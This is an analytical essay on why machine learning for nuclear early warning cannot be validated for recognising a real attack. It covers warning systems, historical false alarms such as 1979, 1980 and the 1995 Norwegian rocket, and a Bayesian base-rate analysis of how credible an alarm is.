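# Why machine learning cannot be validated for detecting real nuclear attacks

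## How nuclear attack warning works and where machine learning is used

Nuclear early warning systems detect missiles in flight towards a country. The United States and Russia run systems that combine satellites, ground radars and command centres. China is building one, and the other nuclear-armed states have far fewer sensors. The American and Russian systems date from the Cold War, when each superpower feared that the other might destroy its missiles on the ground in a surprise attack. In more than sixty years of operation they have tracked many test flights and space launches, but nobody has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at a country that had such a system.

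Some of these states now want to add machine learning because the sensors produce more signals than people can sort in the minutes available. Machine learning software gets its behaviour from being fitted to examples, not from rules that a programmer writes, and there are no examples of a real nuclear attack. Whether anyone can show that the software would recognise one depends a good deal on its job within the warning system.

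Launch detection and attack assessment need to be distinguished. Launch detection means deciding that a missile or rocket has been launched. Attack assessment means deciding that what the sensors have detected is an attack on one's own country, and of what kind. Military usage tends to treat them as one. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes early warning as a single series of tasks that starts with detection and ends with "attack characterization".

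### One missile, from launch to decision

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Its motors burn for only the first few minutes, and it then coasts through space on an arc that depends on its speed and direction when the motors cut out.

The first signal of a missile launch is the heat of the exhaust plume, which infrared sensors on satellites pick up against the background of the Earth, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The United States has watched for launches this way since 1970, when it put up the first Defense Support Program satellite. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of that line in September 2026. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, consists of ten satellites and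 sensors carried on other satellites. Some are about 22,000 miles up, where each stays over the same part of the globe, and others follow elongated orbits that keep them over the polar regions for longer.

According to GAO, the newest American warning satellites do much of their processing on board. A processor picks out spots in the raw infrared images that could be targets and links successive spots into a "track", a record of the object's position, brightness and movement across the field of view. The satellite then sends the track to the ground as a standard message, not a picture. Many things besides missiles are hot enough to register, and the old Defense Support Program sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

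In the American system, a possible launch triggers an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. According to Hruby and Miller, analysts there check that the satellite detection is legitimate and look for corroboration from ground radar. The satellites detect heat and the radar detects reflected radio waves, and engineers call the requirement for both kinds of evidence "dual phenomenology". Ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it picks up a missile from another continent only once the missile is well into its flight.

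Computers use the radar's measurements to work out where a missile was launched and where it will land. This is feasible for a ballistic missile because its path depends mostly on gravity once the motors stop. Hypersonic gliders are harder to track because they manoeuvre and ground radars detect them later. Hruby and Miller describe the big American warning radars as semi-automatic, with trained staff who set priorities and make a final check that the warning is valid. Analysts at NORAD quickly pass the warning to military and political leaders only if they believe the threat is real. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

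Unlike the American system, in which an analyst assesses the sensor data before leaders are warned, Russia's system automatically sends a warning to the leadership when it records a launch. The duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is the practice of retaliating based on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Relying on warning systems is riskier under this practice than it would be if leaders could wait to see whether anything exploded. The argument for it is that an attacker knows where missile silos are, so a country that waits may lose the missiles in them.

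Declassified American documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, allow a rough estimate of the time available to decide on a response. The first missile warning radars, in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. With radar alone, that leaves about eight minutes for analysts to assess the signal, for someone to reach the president, and for the president to choose. Satellites give much more time because they detect the launch itself. Hruby and Miller put the decision time for an intercontinental attack at about 15 minutes.

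Shorter flights leave much less time to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and one fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan might arrive even sooner. On the figures above, a leader who insisted on launching before the missile landed would have almost no time to think.

American officials argued for decades about whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, made the deterrence argument in 1970, writing that the option could make a Soviet strike on the Minuteman fields unattractive. The main argument against it is that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back. An analysis for the National Security Council around 1960 had already raised doubts about firing them on the basis of a warning system alone. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military aide, objected that the warning systems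 were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missile fields had begun. On 9 November of that year NORAD received a false warning of a strategic attack.

The United States nevertheless kept the option of launching on warning. Under a Reagan directive, it would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners unsure. According to the National Security Archive, remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture. China may be moving the same way. In testimony to Congress, US Air Force general Gebara (2026) referred to a Chinese policy shift towards "a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture".

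One argument for using software is that sorting signals faster could give leaders some extra minutes. Hruby and Miller describe a case in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts had already observed preparations, and leaders receive an alert before any radar has confirmed the launch. Leaders could start deliberating and adjust if the radar then detected nothing. This gives them more time only if they wait for the radar, because acting on the early alert skips a check without adding time to deliberate.

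### How a machine learning model is trained and used

To tell missile tracks from other tracks with hand-written rules, an engineer might classify an object as a missile if it exceeds a certain speed and keeps accelerating for a certain number of seconds. Anyone can read this rule and dispute it. Autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants use hand-written rules.

With machine learning, engineers instead collect many past tracks and label each one as missile or not, according to the known correct answer (the ground truth). Each track becomes a list of numbers for things like speed, altitude and brightness. The model is a formula that turns those numbers into a score using many adjustable values, or parameters, which start out more or less arbitrary. A training procedure repeatedly runs the examples through the formula, compares each score with the correct answer, and adjusts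 the parameters to reduce the error. The engineers then test the model on tracks they kept out of training, to check that it has learned general patterns and has not just memorised the examples.

The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use. The model scores each new track, and a threshold chosen by people determines whether the track is classified as a missile. A stricter threshold shows operators fewer non-missile tracks but raises the chance that the software will discard a real missile.

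A rules-based system fails when it meets a condition for which nobody wrote a rule, while a machine learning model fails when it meets a situation unlike its training examples, and usually produces a score anyway. Hruby and Miller point out that machine learning tends to cover many more conditions than rules do if there is enough data, but that its results are probabilistic and it may be impossible to establish why it produced a given result. They also report that some experts expected nuclear systems to keep using rules because the consequences of failure are so severe. That expectation has proved wrong, at least for missile tracks.

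### Programmes under way

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation in nuclear systems back decades. Much less public information is available about modern machine learning in these systems, and most of it concerns one American project.

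That project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the defence company Northrop Grumman has been developing for the US Space Force. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force article, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A "false alarm" here is a false track, a moving signal that turns out not to be a missile, rather than a false report of nuclear attack, which is far rarer. The two figures imply about five real events a month, but space launches alone averaged more than 16 a month in 2023, so the figures may well count different things.

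The software scores each track in real time on dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study that used actual data on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real event. At the Space Force's ratio of false to real tracks, operators would still have to sort through about 240 false tracks for each real one.

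Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software rates as false. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events that operators see. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, in January 2024 that the system would present a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. Labelling a track is a much milder intervention than removing it from the screen, because the operator can overrule the label. Stengel said the reason for the software is that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. He also said that developers have to add countries' new and modified weapons to the training scenarios.

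The project's current status is unclear. The Space Force planned to accept it for operations by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the date for operational use, but there seems to be no public announcement that this happened. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* still calls it a "concept" and puts the reduction in false tracks at 70%. In September 2025 the Space Force did accept other new processing software for its missile-warning satellites, a package named FORGE, but Space Systems Command, which buys such systems, did not mention machine learning in its announcement. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still used the phrase "if successful" about the false-track software.

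A newer and more ambitious project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is still at the proposal stage. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to bid. It wants software that combines satellite imagery, radar feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and displays new data within five seconds, preferably two. The software must attach a confidence score to its alerts and show its reasoning. It should also assign events to "specific threat actors", which goes well beyond sorting tracks and some way towards attack assessment.

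The Unit's description of the project does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), a Defense News report, treats the project as missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi discusses it as a possible part of nuclear early warning. Either reading is plausible, since the same kinds of sensor serve both purposes, but there is no public commitment to use it for nuclear warning.

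The alerts described in the call are to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human in the loop makes the final decision, while a human on the loop supervises a machine that acts unless someone steps in. American policy on nuclear weapons favours a human in the loop. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that the country will keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has likewise said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Cotton's word "informing" ought to cover warning, but neither statement makes clear whether a filter that drops tracks before any analyst sees them would comply. In 2020, however,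 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued to Congress for humans on the loop in missile detection, for the sake of speed.

Very little is public about other countries' use of machine learning in early warning. Hruby and Miller found initial indications in 2021 that China might adopt it, and Chinese researchers have published work on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one assessment. Neither establishes that China has an operational programme. Russia announced that it would use AI in an upgrade of its national defence control centre in Moscow, which gathers information on threats and offers officers possible responses. How Russia processes its early-warning data is not public.

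## What validation requires, and which parts of the task have real data

Before a country relies on software like this, its engineers need to validate it. That means showing, with evidence independent of the design, that the system does its real task well enough for people to depend on it. The *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the American standards agency, takes its definition of validation from the international quality standard ISO 9000: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Validation therefore always concerns one particular use. Software might be valid for sorting missile tracks in peacetime but not for judging whether a war has started.

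Verification is a narrower check that the software matches its specification. If the specification requires a score for every track within one second, engineers can verify that with a timer, whether or not the scores are any good. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) covers verification and validation of military models, along with accreditation, the official decision to accept a model for a given purpose. Machine learning makes verification harder too. In an outline of a standard for testing AI, NIST notes that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable, and that test results often show tendencies rather than definite measures. A model that scores tracks on a few dozen features is probably small by comparison, so these limits may matter less for missile tracks than for software that also reads intelligence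 reports.

A good score on held-out data (examples that engineers keep out of training) is closer to validation but still falls short. Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so the score estimates how the model will do on more data of the same kind. Northrop Grumman's false-track software discarded no real event in its proof-of-concept study, but those events were various kinds of launches, none of them a nuclear attack on the United States. The result is therefore decent evidence about launch detection but no evidence about attack assessment. More generally, Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against ground truth.

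### Four questions in one warning

Anyone who warns of a nuclear attack has to determine whether the sensor is working, whether it has detected a launch, whether the missile is heading toward them, and whether this is a nuclear attack. There is a lot of real data for some of these questions and none for the last.

Warning equipment fails often enough to provide some real data. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), NORAD staff estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980. On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed missiles that did not exist. Engineers ran the system in the same configuration until the error came back three days later, and investigators then traced it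 to a faulty circuit that put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained zeros. Few labels are more reliable than one confirmed this way, and engineers can produce more examples by breaking equipment on purpose.

Other events never got such a clear answer. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's White House memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Two days later, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) listed the cause as still undetermined. Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction, and a falling Soviet space object now looked less probable. A year later Hart and Goldwater gave the cause as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Investigators may have found new evidence in the meantime,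 or the best available guess may have become the official answer. Anyone using the event to train a model would have to choose a label, and the model would be trained as if the label were certain. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, notes a related problem: it is not clear who decided that the unrecorded errors at NORAD were random failures, or how.

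Data on launches are much better. States have launched test missiles and space rockets for more than sixty years, and in 1980 American satellites were already matching the infrared signature of a burning motor against signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. A missile's exhaust plume does not depend on whether the warhead is nuclear, so a test launch is representative of a wartime launch, at least for a single missile of the same type.

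Wars have added more examples. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). In 2026 American forces in the Middle East have had to search surveillance data quickly for drone attacks and missile launches (Medill on the Hill, *Data and decisions*, 2026). Russia regularly attacks Ukrainian cities with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at the same time, according to a Ukrainian news report (InternetUA, *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони*, 2026). These salvos are useful because they show sensors many objects at once, but most of the missiles have much shorter ranges than those that would be used in a nuclear attack on the United States or Russia. Nobody has recorded hundreds of intercontinental missiles rising together. Hruby and Miller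 note that engineers may need simulated signatures, based on the physics of rocket combustion, for newer or less tested missiles.

Predictions of whether a missile is heading toward a country can also be checked, because every missile comes down somewhere. Nobody has fired an intercontinental missile at an enemy, but the same equations of motion apply in any direction, so tests over a country's own ranges are good practice for calculating where an attacking missile would land. For hypersonic gliders, Hruby and Miller suggest that software could match possible manoeuvres to probable high-value targets. The prediction improves as the software tracks the glider for longer, but leaders then have less time to respond. There is also little flight data for gliders, and a list of probable targets is partly a guess about what the enemy wants to hit.

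No real nuclear attack has left a record that would help a model to interpret satellite and radar data. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki from aircraft in 1945, well over a decade before the first missile warning radars. Hruby and Miller nevertheless think that a well-trained system could be better and faster than people at telling a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. They suggest that distinguishing a real nuclear attack from a conventional attack or an unexpected phenomenon might be the most stabilising use of AI with advanced sensors. But they also warn that training data for early warning are relatively sparse, and that protocols for validating such systems did not exist in 2021.

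The closest thing to an attack in the records is the simulated Soviet strike that caused NORAD's false warning on 9 November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape of a massive attack into a live computer. Lin argues that an AI given all the sensor data and asked whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have mistaken the simulation for a real one. That seems too strong, because the answer depends on where the software gets its data. According to Forden and colleagues, officials discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Software with access to that data could have flagged the mismatch, unlike software that received only the contaminated computer's output.

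### Two real launches that were not attacks

The four questions are fairly easy to separate on paper. Two incidents in which a real rocket set off a real alert show whether they can also be separated in practice.

On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, Soviet forces launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. American sensors detected the launches, which were routine. But computers also calculate a "fan" for each missile, roughly the area where it could come down, and one fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. The aircraft that served as the president's emergency command post began to roll. Five minutes later the conference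 ended, because the missiles' impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. (Odom's memo mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater count four.)

The sensors worked and the launches were real. The only error was in one missile's predicted path, and a few more minutes of data corrected it. A model that predicts impact points could learn from this event because the actual impact point is known. Nobody had to judge whether it was a nuclear attack, because a missile that lands in Kamchatka isn't an attack on North America.

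The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 is a harder case. Scientists from Norway and the United States launched a four-stage Black Brant XII from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had sent notice the month before, giving a launch period of several weeks and the expected impact areas. The notice may have got lost in Moscow, or officials may have filed it without realising that this rocket was much larger than any of the more than 600 launched from Andøya before.

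Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the Russian radars would have detected. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rocket much as the discarded first stage of an American Trident submarine missile trails the rest of the missile. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident burning its second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at a similar point. Forden and colleagues think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern.

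The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it could in principle still have been the start of an attack. Its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high up on that route could blind the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues think Russian leaders were reassured mainly by satellites watching the American missile fields, which detected no launches. The rocket was a real launch and its direction was clear within minutes, but its purpose was uncertain.

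The accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) disagree about how dangerous this was. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, claimed to have used the "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to military commanders, for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the computers "classified it as a combat missile" and that officials resolved the matter in minutes. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. On any of these accounts, the computers misidentified the type of rocket, and people corrected the error with information that the radar did not provide.

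*Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (Jamestown Foundation, 1999) reports that Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket in January 1999 and that a spokesman treated it as routine. Norway had given notice, as it had in 1995. A model trained before 1995 on small research rockets and submarine missiles would probably have classified the Black Brant as a missile. A model trained after 1995 could have had the correct label for it. Engineers can correct errors about launches this way, one at a time, as long as each unexpected launch turns out to be harmless.

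If working sensors detect hundreds of launches from an enemy's missile fields, and the tracks lead to one's own missile silos, there seems to be little left to decide. Tested software could therefore contribute a lot to a correct judgment about a massive attack, even without data from real nuclear attacks. Validation is harder for ambiguous events, sensor readings serious enough that someone must judge whether they could be an attack, such as a few missiles on an odd path or a fault that imitates a large raid. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that a false or misread warning would unfold in essentially the same way as a real attack, which is why it is so hard to recognise as an accident. Software would add most in these ambiguous cases, but nobody has a real attack to compare them with.

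### Where machine learning has a good case

The case for machine learning is strong for the sensor, launch and direction questions. Real examples come in constantly, and the right answer is usually known soon after, when a missile lands or a technician finds the broken part. Operators can therefore count the software's mistakes and retrain it.

Hruby and Miller describe how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches from the same place. A poor match would be a reason to doubt the satellite warning before radar could confirm or contradict it. They also mention reports that NORAD and the Defense Innovation Unit were already building a system, called Pathfinder, to combine data from military, commercial and government sensors.

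Hruby and Miller, like Agahi, also see a use for machine learning in fault detection, where software looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. In the June 1980 episode, staff at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts had different numbers. A simple program could make the same comparisons, so this kind of check may not need machine learning. An automatic check might still have prevented a good deal of confusion, since the alert on 3 June took more than half an hour to wind down.

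According to Agahi, AI may be effective at detecting launches, but deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. The real data have about the same limit. The wording of the software's output matters too. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, give the example of software trained to detect missile fuelling. If it reports "fueling", an analyst might look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may not be warranted. Similarly, engineers can test "launch detected, predicted impact in the north Pacific" against past cases, but they can't do this for "attack under way".

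### The argument

The argument against validating machine learning for attack assessment has five premises:

1. To validate software that learns from examples, engineers need representative cases of the task with known answers, independent of the ones they used to build it.
2. No such cases exist for nuclear attack.
3. Simulated data, which are artificial sensor readings from a model of what an attack would look like, cannot replace the missing cases. Testing on them shows whether the software agrees with the model's assumptions, which may be wrong.
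4. An opponent can change the inputs, either by attacking in an unfamiliar way or by spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a sensor or its software. Good results on past data might then no longer apply.
5. Human checking does not close the gap. The person checking has little time and no past attack to compare with, and may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

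If these premises hold, nobody can validate machine learning for recognising a real nuclear attack, even if engineers validate it for launches, tracks and sensor faults. The software might well recognise a real attack correctly, but nobody could show beforehand that it would.

An obvious objection is that the same argument applies to existing warning systems. None has ever faced a real attack, so nobody has validated the radars, the hand-written rules or the analysts at NORAD against one either. Podvig partly supports this objection, suggesting in 2023 that it may not matter much whether AI did some of the processing, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. Podvig notes that in June 1980 operators gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though their own sensor data showed no attack.

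Older warning systems also lack real attacks to test against, and they deserve less trust than they sometimes get. But engineers can dispute a hand-written rule on its merits, and an analyst can phone another command post or may know that Norway launches research rockets. A machine learning model's reliability depends almost entirely on its examples. The lack of real attacks is therefore a bigger problem for machine learning than for the rules and people it would support, though how much bigger depends on how good the substitutes for real cases are.

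## Base rates and the credibility of an alarm

Even if engineers knew exactly how often a warning system made mistakes, most of its alarms could still be false. Attacks are far rarer than the harmless events that resemble them, so even a tiny error rate on those events can produce many more false alarms than true ones. How low the error rate must be depends on how probable an attack is.

Engineers describe the accuracy of a warning system with two rates. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that it would flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ambiguous events that it flags as attacks. A leader who receives an alarm needs to know the probability that it is true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. This probability depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the probability of an attack before taking the alarm into account.

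### Bayes' theorem for an alarm

Let p be the probability that an ambiguous event is an attack, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either the event is an attack and the system detects it, which has probability p × D, or the event is harmless and the system gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × F. The probability that an alarm is true is the share of all alarms that come from attacks:

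P(attack | alarm) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The vertical bar means "given". This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes.

Suppose that a country's sensors record 80 ambiguous events a year, that the probability of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that an attack would appear as a single event. The probability that a given event is an attack, p, is then 1 in 80,000. Suppose also that the software detects 99% of attacks (D) and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events (F). In the formula, pD is about 0.0000124 and (1 − p)F is about 0.001. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore 0.0000124 divided by 0.0010124, or about 1.2%.

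Over 1,000 years the sensors would record 80,000 ambiguous events, one of which would be an attack. The software would very probably flag the attack, but it would also flag about 80 harmless events, or about one every twelve years. Although false alarms would be rare, only one alarm in 81 would be true.

For an alarm to be 99% credible, true alarms would have to be 99 times as common as false ones. That requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 8 million, which is 8,000 times lower than in the example. At 80 events a year, it would take 100,000 years to collect 8 million events to test it on. Improving the detection rate barely helps. Even if the software caught every attack, only 1.2% of its alarms would be true, compared with 0.6% if it caught half.

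In peacetime, the credibility of an alarm depends mostly on the false alarm rate, which engineers can begin to measure on harmless events. The detection rate, which they cannot measure without real attacks, has little effect.

### Where the numbers come from

Eighty events a year is close to the American count for 1979. When NORAD's sensors detect something that needs evaluation, duty officers at the main command posts hold a missile display conference. The next step is a threat assessment conference, and the last is a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

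Hart and Goldwater reported 78 missile display conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980. Another 3,703 routine conferences in those eighteen months dealt with other detections or with changes to the sensors. There were four threat assessment conferences, on the Oregon radar report, the training tape, the Soviet submarine launches and the faulty circuit. The duty officer called the one on the faulty circuit mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

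The figure of 80 is near the low end of a longer series. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255 possible-threat conferences for 1977 to 1983. With the other numbers unchanged, an alarm would be true 0.4% of the time at 255 events a year and 2.3% of the time at 43.

Some of the increase in alarms may have had little to do with outside events. Marsh (1985), in the US Naval Postgraduate School thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, attributes the apparent rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Policy partly determines which events count as ambiguous, so it also partly determines the base rate per event.

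There were 999 possible-threat conferences over the seven years. By Barrett and colleagues' figures, there were also six threat assessment conferences, or about one for every 170 possible threats. (The ratio is rough, because the training tape and the faulty circuit produced alerts without any sensor detection.) None of the 999 led to a missile attack conference. This record is consistent with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, or much lower, for people and machines together, so the example does not assume an especially high rate for the software. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, 2019), a paper from the US National Defense University, describes a rate of 1 in 1,000 as difficult to achieve for one kind of imaging radar.

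An alarm's credibility falls further if the software screens more events. If it had screened all 1,622 missile display conferences of 1979 at the same error rate, it would have reported more than one false attack that year, and only about 0.06% of such alarms would be true. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that in mass screening generally, the probability that a flag is correct falls towards zero as the number of cases grows and the number of real targets stays the same.

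The attack probability of 1 in 1,000 a year is a guess, but the history of war offers one way to test it. Standley and colleagues used a database of wars between states from 1816 to 2007 to estimate that NATO has about an 8.8% chance of being attacked in any year, a calculation they call simplistic. Multiplying this by probabilities from a curve they fitted to combat deaths gives roughly 1 in 600 a year for an attack that leads to more than a million deaths, and 1 in 3,400 for more than ten million. The guess lies between these, which is mildly reassuring. But nearly all of those wars involved no nuclear weapons, and the estimate for more than ten million deaths extends the curve past the end of the data. If the true probability of attack were ten times higher than the guess, an alarm would be true 11% of the time, and if it were ten times lower, 0.12%.

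### The same problem in computer security

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Doctors and statisticians have long known about it, and many engineers learned about it from computer security, where intrusion detection software searches network activity for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

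Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. One record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion, close to the 1 in 80,000 in the nuclear example. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms. Several published systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

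Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) found in a US Army Research Laboratory paper, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, that machine learning had improved matters only slightly. Most detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and rates of 1 in 1,000 were rare. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of alarms that are false. In the nuclear example, the false alarm rate is 0.1% but nearly 99% of alarms are false, so a buyer who took 0.1% to be the share of false alarms would think almost every alarm was real.

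Unlike nuclear attacks, computer intrusions happen all the time, so security engineers can measure how common they are and test their software on real ones. Even so, Axelsson reports that in a large American evaluation, detection rates fell sharply when the software faced types of attack that were new to it, as every nuclear attack would be to a warning system.

Base rates also affect how to read a machine learning model's score. Engineers usually include far more attacks in their data than occur in reality, because a model would learn little from one attack in 80,000 examples. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. Suppose that half of the training examples were attacks and that the model learned to score a certain kind of event at 99%. If the score is accurate for that mixture, attacks are 99 times as likely as harmless causes to produce such an event. With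 a real base rate of 1 in 80,000, the probability of an attack is then about 0.12%. Engineers can easily make this correction, but only if they know the real base rate. The same applies to the confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to attach to alerts.

### The probability of attack in a crisis

The main objection to the example is that it describes a calm year. Leaders would be most likely to act on an alarm during a crisis, when an attack is much more probable. Bayes' theorem gives very different answers for the same software, with a 99% detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, depending on the probability that it starts from. (Statisticians call this starting probability the prior.)

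| Probability that the event is an attack, before the alarm | Probability that the alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 80,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

The objection is correct. With a prior of 10%, the alarm is about 99% credible, even without any improvement to the software. But that credibility now depends mostly on the prior, which is a guess that nobody can check because no crisis has ended in a nuclear attack on a country with a warning system. Two sensible advisers might put the prior at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The first would treat the alarm as almost certainly real, while the second would think it as likely false as true.

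An analyst can also easily set the prior too high by applying the chance of an attack during a whole crisis to each event in it. At the example's rate, a month-long crisis would include about seven ambiguous events. If the chance of an attack during that month is 10%, the prior for each event would be about 1.4%, not 10%, and the alarm would be about 93% credible.

The false alarm rate may also change in a crisis. Both sides move forces and hold exercises, so unusual events may be more common and harder to interpret. If the software wrongly flagged 1 harmless event in 10 under these conditions, and the prior probability of an attack were 10%, an alarm would be true only about half the time. Engineers could measure the false alarm rate in peacetime and still not know what it would be in a crisis.

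The American system has in effect used crisis priors before. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, as writing that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. Blair pointed out that high tension and a single false alarm could together have persuaded NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way. In a crisis, NORAD might have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have caused it.

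Software that combines sensor data with intelligence reports could make this worse. If its output already reflects political tension, leaders who believe the alarm more readily because of that tension are counting the same evidence twice.

Estimates differ on how often a false alarm would occur during a crisis. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning. On the example's figures, the chance in a month-long crisis is under 1%. The estimates probably differ mostly because they count different events as false alarms. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every possible-threat conference as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically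 if officers took too long to resolve one. That criticism seems right to the extent that people can choose to wait. But any false alarm that did occur would look as credible as a true one, so leaders who put their prior at 10% would calculate a 99% probability of attack when there was none.

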